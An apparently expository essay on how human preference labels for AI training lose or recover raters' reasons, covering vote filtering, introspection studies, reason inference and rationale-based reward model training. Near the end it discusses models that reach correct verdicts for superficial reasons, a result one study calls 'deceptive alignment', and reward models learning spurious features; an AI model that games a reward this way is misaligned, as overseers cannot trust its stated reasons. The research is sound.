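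Authors complain that they cannot tell which of several mistakes they have made. A LessWrong user suggested that AI might explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have found no sign of alien civilisations, and received several downvotes. It was unclear whether the voters thought there was no paradox or that AI could not explain it. One reader guessed at the objection that an AI which had destroyed its makers should also have left visible traces. The author replied that silent downvotes prevent this sort of conversation. As a compromise, an EA Forum author proposed letting voters pick from a few common reasons, such as tone, disagreement with the main claims or bad writing, and showing the results to the post's author.

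Writing a reason may also change the vote. One LessWrong user sometimes noticed a bias while trying to explain a downvote, and then cancelled the vote. If that is common, asking for a reason could make votes more accurate even if nobody reads the answer.

People usually defend silent votes by arguing that voters would cast far fewer if they had to comment. One LessWrong user predicted that the result would be more bad content, because few voters would write the explanations that authors hope for. The jury theorem gives an idea of how much accuracy might be lost. If each voter is right 60% of the time and a comment requirement cut the voters on a post from 101 to 11, the majority's accuracy would fall from 98% to 75%. To keep it at 98%, the remaining 11 would each have to be right about 78% of the time. People who can explain a vote may be better judges, but a rise from 60% to 78% is a lot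 to expect.

In *Are downvotes needed?*, a discussion on the question-and-answer network Codidact, one contributor argues that voters and commenters can divide the work. A reader with no time to write downvotes a flawed post, and another sees the downvote and explains the problem. Another contributor replies that on Stack Overflow a few downvotes usually led to a closed or deleted question, with little constructive criticism. Codidact is much smaller, and its defenders think its culture is different. An EA Forum user has suggested that downvoters upvote a comment that already states their objection, which relies less on goodwill. The post's author then learns how many people share the objection, and each additional voter only has to click once more.

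Zuegel (2020), in *The silence is deafening*, worries more about disapproval that nobody expresses at all. If a guest starts shouting at a dinner party, the others go quiet and glare, and the guest knows at once what they think. Online, reasonable people scroll past an angry post or block the poster. Only people willing to join a fight reply, so the poster concludes that everyone who disagrees is a jerk. Zuegel suggests a downvote count that only the poster can see, and a friend of Zuegel's suggests counting only downvotes from people the poster follows.

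A private downvote would tell authors that people they respect disapprove, but probably not why. Someone glared at for shouting can tell the reason because the glare comes right after the shouting, whereas a downvote on a long post could refer to any sentence in it. LessWrong readers who discussed the essay also worried that some trolls enjoy disapproval, and that organised groups could use private downvotes to silence opponents. Counting only downvotes from followed accounts would limit the second problem.

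Zuegel sent private messages with explanations to people who were being combative on Twitter. At least a dozen people received one, and all but one responded with a constructive conversation. Zuegel chose whom to write to and advises against trying this with people who profit from conflict, so the success rate would be lower for a typical angry poster. Writing a message also takes much more effort than voting, which is why Zuegel made only about a dozen attempts in several years.

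### How filtering removes disagreement

Raters who judge answers for AI training don't have these reasons to stay silent, since giving judgements is their job. But researchers can still remove the raters' disagreement afterwards. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) describes each step of this removal for an Nvidia dataset that predates the ones discussed so far.

Three to five raters compared each pair of answers on a scale from −3 to 3, like the one for HelpSteer3-Preference, and explained their choice in writing. They could reject both answers as invalid, but they could not record a tie because the scale had no zero. The researchers wanted raters to choose a side and look harder for small differences. If two answers still seemed equal, raters were instructed under the guidelines to prefer the shorter one.

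The researchers then took the rounded mean of the three closest judgements, as in HelpSteer3-Preference. They dropped every pair whose three closest judgements were more than two points apart, and every pair whose mean was zero. The table shows how agreement rose, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. It penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so −3 against 3 counts nine times as much as −1 against 1.

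| Stage | What the researchers removed | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judgements | Only skipped pairs and "neither is valid" | 0.489 |
| After the check for spread | Outlying judgements and 10% of pairs | 0.843 |
| After the check for zero averages | A further 22% of pairs | 0.878 |

Together the two checks removed about 30% of the pairs and left 7,118. In every remaining pair with three retained judgements, all three favoured the same answer. Because the scale has no zero, three judgements that favour different answers can stay within two points of each other only if each is −1 or 1. Any such mixture averages to a third of a point either way, which rounds to zero, so the checks removed those pairs too.

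The higher kappa is therefore weak evidence that the labels are good. If three people judged each pair by tossing a coin, they would all agree on about a quarter of the pairs, and a researcher who kept only those would have perfect agreement on random labels. The HelpSteer2 raters clearly did better than chance, since their raw agreement was moderate and reward models trained on the filtered pairs performed well on a standard benchmark. Filtering probably removed many careless judgements, but kappa would have risen whether the discarded raters were careless or simply had different tastes.

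The 22% of pairs that averaged to zero were mostly mild disagreements, in which two raters slightly preferred one answer and the third slightly preferred the other. A reward model could have learned from these pairs, because under the Bradley-Terry formula a two-to-one split suggests a score difference of about 0.7, whereas a unanimous choice sets no upper limit on the difference. The 10% dropped because their ratings varied widely included stronger conflicts, such as a pair rated −3, −1, 2 and 3.

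The missing tie option had mixed effects. Wang and colleagues found that raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs whose answers had received the same helpfulness score. They take this as evidence that comparisons can capture differences too small to show up in a five-point rating. That is plausible, but some of those preferences may come from the rule about length. If three raters consider two answers equal and follow the rule, they will all choose the shorter one, and the pair will pass every check as a unanimous preference.

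Raters had to choose the better of two answers, but about 7.6% of their written explanations did not state which was better, and some of these said that the two were equal. The researchers excluded all of these explanations because they wanted a uniform format that software could read. For the main set, they then picked one explanation per pair from a rater who agreed with the final label. A larger set holds 24,698 explanations but averages only 2.71 per pair, which suggests that it also leaves out the outlying raters.

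### Why raters disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined and released the individual judgements behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, another preference dataset. They called a pair diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. In HelpSteer2, 24% of pairs were diverging, and in MultiPref, 39% were. They then read samples of these pairs and judged what had caused the disagreement. A pair could have several causes, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

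| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Most of the disagreements therefore seem to come from legitimate differences in what people want. A beginner and a physicist can reasonably prefer different explanations of Schrödinger's cat. Even disagreements over responses with errors did not always reflect careless rating, since raters may notice the same mistake and disagree about how much it matters.

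However, the causes are the researchers' interpretations, and they agreed only moderately when assigning them (kappa of about 0.6). Two raters who disagree about a long answer may have firm preferences, or each may have chosen on a whim. Asking the same people again, as Saravanan and colleagues propose, would help to distinguish these cases.

Ordinary reward models fail to capture disagreement between raters, whatever its cause. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict averaged helpfulness ratings on HelpSteer2's five-point scale. On pairs where the raters agreed, it scored one answer 1.57 points above the other. On pairs where raters strongly preferred opposite answers, the gap was still 1.34. Training on every rater's judgement instead of the average did not solve the problem, because the model could still output only one score per answer.

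The researchers then trained models to predict the distribution of ratings. One version estimated the chance of each rating from 1 to 5 and flagged an answer as divisive if both extremes were likely. Given one strongly split pair and one agreed pair from HelpSteer2, it identified the split one about 65% of the time. Ordinary reward models did so 48% to 49% of the time, no better than guessing, though they were slightly more accurate at predicting which answer raters preferred. Another version predicted preferences as accurately as the ordinary models but identified the split pair only 58% of the time. Models can evidently recover some information about disagreement from the text alone, but these would still miss much of it.

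Disagreement also disappears when language models judge other models in tests. A judge that Zhang and colleagues examined picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed, about the same share as for pairs on which they agreed. This can penalise a chatbot for a reasonable policy. In six ambiguous cases from another test, one chatbot asked the user to clarify the request, and the judge marked that answer as the loser in five.

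Keeping individual judgements at least lets later researchers look for such problems. Nvidia did this for HelpSteer3, in which each of the 40,476 pairs has up to three individual preferences and a short reason for each. But that project also kept only the three judgements that agreed most, so the release probably omits the raters who disagreed most with the others.

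## Whether people can state their reasons, and whether choices reveal them

The short reasons that Nvidia's raters wrote for HelpSteer3 can explain their choices only if the reasons are true. The strongest objection to asking for reasons is that people often don't know why they preferred something, and give a plausible guess without realising they are guessing.

### Explanations that were wrong

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the classic case for this objection in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which pair was the best quality, and explained why. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

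In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Eight such cues doubled the average frequency of the target words, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the cues. They explained that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Some of these explanations were probably right, because about half of the students who gave a target word would have given it without the cue. The cue may also have worked partly because a student's mother used Tide.

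In a third study, whose task was closer to judging a chatbot, students watched an interview with a teacher who acted warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Most of those who saw the cold version rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent as irritating, although these were the same in both. They denied that disliking him had affected these ratings, and said instead that these traits had made them dislike him. Similarly, a rater annoyed by a chatbot's refusal might sincerely complain about its tone.

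Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices using general beliefs about cause and effect, which an outsider could apply just as well. They had 152 students read an extract from a novel, with or without certain descriptive passages. The passages had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the extract, but students who read them thought the passages had increased its impact, and students who had not read them predicted almost exactly the same effect. On this account, people should explain their choices correctly when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. A rater who rejects an answer because of an obvious error will probably give that reason, but a rater influenced by the answer's length may not mention it.

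These studies don't show how often ordinary explanations are wrong, because Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to make mistakes. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, also argue that position may not have been the real cause of the choices in the stockings study, because shoppers may have looked from left to right and switched to the next pair whenever it was as good as the last. A philosopher commenting on their article adds that identical stockings gave people no difference in quality to report, so the study was like testing colour vision in dim light. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the study tested whether people knew the causes of their decision, not whether they could observe themselves deciding. That distinction matters for theories of introspection, but a company that wants to know what drove a rating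 needs the causes.

In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed about 13% of the swaps at once, and at most 26% when the researchers included suspicions voiced later. When they didn't notice, they explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* recounts that Johansson's team found no significant difference between these explanations and those for real choices in features such as certainty, specificity and emotion. Readers therefore can't assume that a confident, detailed explanation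 is accurate.

Psychologists call this effect choice blindness. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that researchers have replicated it in many domains, and that people sometimes come to like the swapped option more. But its size depends on how researchers measure it. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87 adolescents detected about 10% of swaps at the time, but 55% to 58% when asked afterwards. Some may have noticed but been too polite to object, and others may have claimed to notice only because the question made them suspicious. In a second experiment, children spotted 51% to 63% of swapped toys immediately. Choice blindness requires somebody to tamper with the choice, which does not happen in ordinary rating work, so it shows that people can invent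 reasons fluently but not how often they do so when nobody has deceived them.

### Explanations that were right

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) studied choices without deception. In five studies, people chose between options with several attributes, such as homes to rent, and then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers also estimated these weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies, so people's reports accounted for roughly a third to three-quarters of the variation in the estimated weights. Between a third and a half of participants also described their method of choosing entirely correctly, two to three times as many as expected by chance. A sample of decision scientists had expected people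 to know much less about their own weights.

This is better evidence about normal choices than the stocking study, but the task was probably easier than rating chatbot answers. A person choosing a home can see that they need to compare rent and size, while a rater with two long answers has to work out how they differ and which differences mattered.

A rationale can also be useful when it is wrong about why the rater chose an answer. Suppose the rater in the Euro 2024 pair preferred answer 1 because it was longer, but wrote "answer 1 names the right team." That rationale would mislead a researcher studying bias, but it is still true of the answer, and it would give a reward model a better standard than length. Likewise, if a commenter on a forum points out a real error, the author can correct it whether or not the error caused the downvote. The experiments cast the most doubt on rationales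 about taste or overall impression, which nobody can check against the text.

### How explaining changes a judgement

Asking people for a reason may also alter their judgement. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th for a consumer magazine. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating the jams, and the others did an unrelated task. The average correlation between students' ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.55 for those who had not analysed their reasons and 0.11 for those who had. Wilson and Schooler suggested that analysing reasons had drawn students' attention to qualities that were easy to put into words but had little to do with how good the jam was.

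One criticism is that students need not like the same jam as experts. Wilson and other colleagues partly answered it in 1993 with a study that used the students' own satisfaction as the standard. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had analysed their reasons tended to choose different posters from the rest and were less satisfied with them a few weeks later. However, jams and posters are unusually hard to discuss. Someone who has to explain why a piece of code is wrong will often think about the features that matter.

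The main reply to Wilson and Schooler is that people may judge more carefully if they have to justify themselves. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on this in 1999 and found that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought mainly when people know in advance that they must explain themselves to an audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know. People tend to move towards the audience's views if they know them, and to defend their decision if they have already committed themselves.

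Raters seldom meet all these conditions. Nvidia's raters, for example, had guidelines that told them what the company wanted, so having to give reasons could have made them follow the guidelines more closely without thinking harder about the answers. Also, an unexpected request for a reason after the vote protects the first impression from the kind of damage seen with the jams, but it comes too late to make raters judge more carefully.

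Pesonen (2022), in *Argumentation, cognition, and the epistemic benefits of cognitive diversity*, offers a different defence. He accepts that many stated reasons are rationalisations, and that rationalising can harden opinions if nobody challenges them. But he argues that once people state a reason, others can criticise it and the speaker can notice a gap in it. The LessWrong user who cancelled a downvote after failing to explain it noticed such a gap. Criticism from others requires a reader who replies, which a rater typing a reason into a form normally doesn't have. Pesonen's argument is theoretical, so it does not establish how often such corrections happen.

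The most direct evidence from rating work is an experiment published in 2016 by Tyler McDonnell, Matthew Lease and colleagues. Crowd workers judged how relevant web pages were to search queries, and some had to copy out the passage that supported their judgement. Across about 10,000 judgements, this requirement made ratings more reliable, and experienced workers needed almost no extra time. Explaining why one chatbot answer beats another is harder than copying a passage, so requiring reasons for preference pairs would probably add more time. Because the experiment had a comparison group, it is much stronger evidence than a dataset builder's statement that writing reasons kept raters careful. In HelpSteer2-Preference, all raters explained their choices, so we can't tell from its labels whether explaining improved them.

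### How a model proposes reasons

Researchers can instead collect only votes and infer the reasons from many of them. They usually have a language model propose the reasons, because it can describe how two texts differ. These proposals need testing, since a language model can justify almost any choice, much as people can.

In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) started with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. They kept 18,319 English votes on single answers, leaving out ties. For each vote, they showed GPT-4o both answers and the winner, and asked which preferences could explain the choice. This produced 4,469 different phrases, which GPT-4o sorted into 230 categories. They dropped every category that applied to fewer than 1% of the votes, and the remaining 21 covered more than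 89% of the phrases. "Clarity" applied to 48% of votes, "thoroughness" to 39%, "accuracy" to 29% and "concise" to 15%.

Vodrahalli and colleagues say the 21 categories capture most of the variation between people, but the 89% is a share of the phrases a model suggested and doesn't measure differences between voters. To check the reasons, they gave 50 people 20 votes each and asked them to tick why somebody else had preferred the winning answer. The options included the model's reason, several reasons taken from other votes, and "other". People ticked the model's reason more than 70% of the time and "other" about 8% of the time. This confirms the reasons are plausible, but Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders also agreed with participants about causes that had no effect. A better test is whether the proposed reasons predict choices.

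### Testing reasons against choices

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, ran such a test on seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. Their method has three steps:

1. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns 32 recurring differences, of which about four are active in a typical pair.
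2. A language model reads five pairs in which a difference is especially strong and describes it, for example as "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description only if the second model's labels match the network's numbers better than chance.
3. A regression estimates how much each difference raises or lowers an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

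The researchers measured prediction by AUC, which is the chance that a method rates answer A's prospects higher in a pair that A won than in a pair that answer B won. Guessing gives 0.5. The described differences scored 0.672 on average, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model that gives no reasons. They recovered about two-thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing, which is a good result for a short list that people can read.

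In one of the datasets, some raters had also explained their choices. Movva and colleagues did not use these explanations to find the differences, so they could compare the two. A language model matched 60.4% of the explanations to at least one of the differences active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for a random set of inactive differences. Stated and inferred reasons therefore overlap by more than chance, although the high rate for random differences suggests that many explanations were vague or that the language model accepted loose matches.

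Votes can also reveal reasons that people might not admit. The strongest pattern in the Arena data was a dislike of refusals. Refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of these refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and the winning answers often contained unsafe content. When the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this pattern was strongest, a reward model trained on the data improved from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. Its other abilities did not measurably decline.

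### Asking people to correct the inferred reasons

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, combined the two approaches by inferring reasons from choices and letting people correct them. They showed a language model pairs of options without revealing which one people had chosen, and it wrote reasons for choosing each. The model therefore could not simply justify the chosen option, as GPT-4o could with the Arena votes. It condensed the reasons into ten dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films, and compared options on each. A Bradley-Terry model turned the comparisons into scores. For each dimension, the researchers then found the direction in the options' numerical representation that best matched the scores.

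About 450 people then made 20 choices between responses to moral dilemmas, and another 449 chose between films. The researchers used 19 of each person's choices to estimate how much that person cared about each dimension, predicted the remaining choice, and repeated this for every choice. After each choice, some participants could also see and edit the reasons the model had inferred. One group could only keep or delete a reason, while another could change its strength on a five-point scale. The researchers used these edits as a starting estimate of the person's preferences, which the choices could override.

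| Change to the method | Gain in accuracy, dilemmas | Gain in accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions in place of ten random ones | 8.1 points | 6.8 points |
| Keeping or deleting reasons, added to the named dimensions | 4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Adjusting the strength of reasons, added to the named dimensions | 2.3 points | 2.6 points |

Random dimensions are a weak baseline for judging named ones. When the researchers instead used the ten directions in which the options varied most, without naming them, predictions were about as good as with named dimensions for films and somewhat worse for dilemmas. Naming the dimensions therefore did not reduce accuracy, and it let people correct the model. The corrections helped most when the model had only a few choices to learn from, which fits the idea that a reason makes up for having few votes.

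The people who kept or deleted reasons about films clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes to one made from their choices alone, even though it predicted their choices no better. As with the Arena reasons, people's approval was a poor guide to accuracy. It is also unclear how well the method would work for chatbots. The 15 dimensions that Wojtowicz and colleagues found for chatbot answers captured only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films. They did not test these dimensions on people.

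### Reasons that predict without causing

A reason can predict choices without having caused them. Movva and colleagues acknowledge this, and one of their results is an example. In a dataset called Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The researchers read the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Raters had probably rejected answers for going off topic, but a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it. The same problem arises with accuracy and length in the 100 confounded pairs.

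Researchers can separate a cause from a correlate by changing one feature and checking whether the judgement changes. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to reward models, which can rescore a rewritten answer instantly. The explainer, a language model, is given two answers and which one scored higher, then proposes a reason, such as more assertive wording. Another model adds that feature to the losing answer and removes it from the winner, changing as little else as possible. The reason passes only if the loser's score rises and the winner's falls. The researchers then trained the explainer by direct preference optimization to favour the kinds of reason that passed.

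They tested three explainers on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models. The ranges below cover all three reward models and, for the trained explainer, three versions.

| Source of the reasons | Passed both rewriting tests | Pointed to the higher-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 19–23% | 72–74% |
| GPT-4o | 35–38% | 75–79% |
| Trained explainer | 38–48% | 82–92% |

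Even the best explainer's reasons pointed to the right answer far more often than they passed the rewriting tests. Clumsy rewriting may have caused some of the failures, and side effects of the edits may have caused some of the passes. Still, the gap suggests that many reasons fit a judgement but had little to do with producing it. The last column is an easier test than predicting a new choice, because the explainer was told which answer had won.

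The same experiment would work on people. Researchers could remove the remarks about sustainability from an answer and ask new raters to compare it with the other answer. But they would have to pay for new judgements for each reason they tested, whereas He and colleagues only had to run the reward model again.

### Reasons too rare to find

Methods that infer reasons from votes also tend to miss rare reasons. Vodrahalli and colleagues dropped any category that accounted for less than 1% of the 18,319 votes, or about 183 votes. If 90 voters had rejected an answer because it recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine, that reason would have either disappeared or been merged into "accuracy", along with errors such as wrong football scores.

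A lower threshold would keep more rare reasons, but researchers who test methods by prediction have little incentive to use one. If a reason decides one vote in 200, and a method would otherwise guess on those votes, adding the reason improves overall accuracy by at most a quarter of a percentage point. Movva and colleagues settled on 32 differences partly because a longer list barely improved prediction and was more repetitive. That is sensible for describing a whole dataset, but a method can predict well and still miss the reason behind a few serious complaints.

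Uncommon tastes are easier to recover if the data record who cast each vote. In Community Alignment, raters preferred lists to paragraphs overall, but Movva and colleagues compared individual raters and estimated that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. A person with an unusual taste shows it in many votes, whereas any one rater may see an answer with a dangerous dose only once. A single written rationale can be enough for researchers to identify that error, correct the dose, and ask other people to judge the answer again.

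## Training experiments that add reasons to preference labels

Researchers with both votes and rationales can train a model on the two together, hoping it learns why an answer won. An early attempt with human rationales did worse than training on the votes alone. Later experiments have mostly done better, though the content of the rationales did not always cause the improvement.

### Copying the raters' explanations

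In October 2024, Wang and colleagues at Nvidia used the written explanations in HelpSteer2-Preference to train a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They gave a language model a prompt and two answers, and trained it to reproduce a rater's explanation followed by a sentence naming the better answer. They trained another copy on the same pairs to name the better answer without an explanation. They also trained Bradley-Terry models, which score each answer separately.

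The researchers tested all of these on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The overall score is the average accuracy across four categories.

| Training | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original language model) | 84.0 | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Explanation, then verdict | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
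| Verdict only | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry with strength of preference and helpfulness ratings | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The model that wrote explanations beat the untrained version by four points, so it learned something from the explanations. But it did worse than the copy that learned only verdicts. Most of that gap comes from the reasoning category, which covers maths and code. In hard chat, the category closest to the training data, it was 2.2 points ahead.

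Wang and colleagues suspect that picking the better of two answers in one step is harder than scoring each separately. That could explain why both of these models trailed the Bradley-Terry models, but not why one trailed the other. To explain the gap between the two, they suggest that a model can learn without help why answers win, and that this is more effective than relying on human explanations. They also warn that the result rests on about 6,600 tasks with free-form explanations, and that more data or more structured explanations could change it.

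The explanations were uneven. Raters had little guidance on how to write them, and only 54% contained the word "because". This figure understates how many gave a reason. One example in the guidelines doesn't use the word, but rejects a list for using capital letters as labels when the prompt had asked for lower case. However, a rater could also write that one answer was clearer and more helpful without explaining further.

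The training method probably did harm as well. The model had to predict every word of an explanation that averaged about 500 characters, while the verdict was only a few words, so most of the training went into matching the raters' phrasing. The model also wrote its explanation first, so a mistaken criticism could lead it to the wrong verdict. But using up to three explanations per pair instead of one raised the score from 86.1 to 88.1.

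Wang and colleagues stopped using RewardBench in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), partly because the correct answers to its maths problems were formatted differently from the incorrect ones. Formatting may therefore explain some of the six-point gap in reasoning between the two models.

The Nvidia researchers tried generative reward models again in 2025, this time with reinforcement learning. The models wrote their own critiques instead of copying the raters'. The generative models' best scores were 84.2% on RM-Bench, where the worse answer may differ from the better one by a single word, and 75.1% on JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, logic, maths and coding. The best Bradley-Terry models scored 82.4% and 73.7%.

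This comparison is not exact, because the generative models started from a different language model already trained in reasoning. An attempt to start from the language model behind the Bradley-Terry versions had failed. The generative models also used more than 100 times as much computing for each judgement. But the result suggests that writing before judging can help even if nobody supplies the reasons, so an experiment with human rationales has to show a gain beyond this effect.

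### Explaining as a second task

Just and colleagues, who also wrote the information-theoretic analysis of rationales, added one term to the loss of direct preference optimization so that the chatbot learns to explain each choice as well:

loss = −log σ( β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)) ) − γ log π(R)

A is the chosen answer, B is the rejected one, and R is the rationale. π is the probability that the chatbot currently assigns to a text, π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula.

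The first half is ordinary direct preference optimization. The two ratios measure how much more likely each answer has become, and β controls how strongly those changes count. The loss falls as A's ratio rises relative to B's. The new term, −γ log π(R), is large if the chatbot assigns the rationale a low probability even when given the prompt, both answers and the result. γ sets the weight of this term.

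Suppose that A has become ten times as likely, B has become a tenth as likely, and β is 0.1. The difference inside the brackets is then 0.46, and the first half of the loss is 0.49. If the rationale has 50 tokens (words or parts of words) and the chatbot gives each one a probability of 50%, the negative logarithm of the rationale's probability is about 35. With γ at 1, as the formula's derivation implies, the rationale would contribute about 70 times as much to the loss as the preference. Just and colleagues left γ adjustable, and setting it to 0.01 would make the two contributions similar.

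Training with rationales reportedly needed as little as a third of the preference pairs to reach the same performance as training without them. With equal data, it raised the chatbot's win rate against its starting version by 8 to 9 percentage points more than ordinary direct preference optimization did. It also reduced the chatbot's tendency to write overlong answers and to become less truthful during training.

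Just and colleagues used rationales written by a language model, not by people. They gave the model the prompt, both answers and the label, and asked it to explain the choice. If human rationales saved as much data, they would be worth collecting whenever an explained vote took less than three times as long as one without an explanation.

A rationale written this way contains no information about the rater beyond the label. If a doctor rejected an answer because it recommended a drug that her hospital does not stock, the language model had no access to that reason. It can still contribute general knowledge about what tends to make answers good. In the 100 pairs where the chosen answer was always longer and more accurate, it would probably have given accuracy as the reason. That would push the chatbot towards accuracy, even if length had swayed the raters.

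The rationales helped even when the model being trained, or a smaller one, wrote them. In those cases, the rationales may have contained no information that the trained model lacked. The benefit could have come from making the model spell out differences between the answers that it could already detect but that a label alone did not point out.

The preferences of the language model that writes the rationales can also enter the training through them. When the rationales mentioned conciseness, the chatbot's answers became much shorter than with ordinary direct preference optimization. If the raters had not cared about length, the chatbot would have learned a preference that came only from the language model.

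### Grading a model on its reasons

Training a model to copy an explanation rewards it for reproducing the explanation's wording. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead let the model write its own reasons and checked how many matched the raters'. They worked mainly at the Chinese company Alibaba and used Nvidia's HelpSteer3 data.

The researchers first had GPT-5 turn the raters' comments on 1,000 pairs of answers into checklists of separate reasons. They told it to keep only specific faults that the text of the answers supported, merge duplicates, and ignore vague, subjective or contradictory remarks. A typical checklist had four or five items. The researchers read 93 of the checklists and found them faithful to the raters' comments.

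They then asked 19 language models to judge the pairs. Each model named the better answer and listed five reasons in order of importance. Another language model compared this list with the raters' reasons and scored each of the raters' reasons from 0 (missing) to 1 (fully matched). Each of the model's reasons could match only one of the raters', so one broad complaint could not count several times. A model's rationale consistency is the average share of the raters' reasons that it recovered.

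One prompt asked for advertisements for "Tips", with the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress and a "count limit 100". Answer A offered four slogans with hashtags, and answer B offered three labelled options. The raters preferred B, and their checklist had four items:

1. Answer A leaves out the name "Tips".
2. Answer A uses hashtags, which do not suit an advertisement.
3. Answer A goes over 100 characters.
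4. Answer B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B, so a test of the verdicts alone would have given them equal marks. But o3 found the missing name, the excess length and the flaw in B, which gave it 3 out of 4, while o3-mini scored 0. o3-mini praised B for its emojis, its labelled options and its claim that they were under 100 characters, but did not check the length of either answer.

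The example also shows that a checklist can depend on interpretation. The user did not say whether the limit meant characters or words. As printed, three of A's four slogans exceed 100 characters if hashtags are counted, and none does otherwise. A judge who did not count hashtags could reasonably reject the third item and lose a point.

The best models in the study recovered only about 40% of the raters' reasons. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many of one rater's reasons a second rater would have listed. The differences between models are more informative. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3 over the whole test, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. These differences changed little when a different language model did the matching, and the models ranked similarly on 207 creative writing pairs annotated by other raters.

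Wang and colleagues call correct verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, this phrase usually refers to a model that behaves well in training to hide different goals. The study gives no evidence that o3-mini was hiding anything, and relying on superficial features would explain its answers.

The researchers then used the checklists for training. They multiplied two numbers to get the reward:

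reward = verdict score × reasons score

The verdict score is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The reasons score depends on how many of the raters' reasons the model found and how early it listed them. Suppose the raters gave four reasons, and the model's first, second and fifth reasons match. At each match, the method calculates the fraction of the model's reasons up to that point that match, which gives 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5. Dividing their sum, 2.6, by the raters' four reasons gives a score of 0.65. If the matches had come third, fourth and fifth, the score would have been 0.36.

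Scoring the reasons lets the model learn from pairs it already judges correctly. The training algorithm samples several judgements of each pair and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If all the sampled verdicts are right, a reward based only on verdicts is the same for each, and the model learns nothing from that pair. The reasons score is still higher for a judgement that cites the missing name than for one that praises the emojis.

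Wang and colleagues compared this with verdict-only training that was otherwise identical. Grading the reasons raised the average score on RM-Bench and JudgeBench from 76.8% to 82.9% for a model with 14 billion parameters, and from 80.3% to 84.6% for one with 30 billion. The gains were larger on JudgeBench. The researchers also used the 30-billion-parameter reward models to train chatbots, which they tested on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts. The score for creative writing was 69% with graded reasons and 62% without. On the other prompts, the scores were 21% and 19%, a difference within the margin of error.

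Verdict-only training and training with graded reasons produced equally good predictions of the raters' verdicts, but verdict-only training made the stated reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 with verdict-only training and rose to 0.37 with graded reasons. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% with verdict-only training and fell to almost zero with graded reasons. Checking an answer for errors takes effort, and a verdict-only reward does not reliably encourage it.

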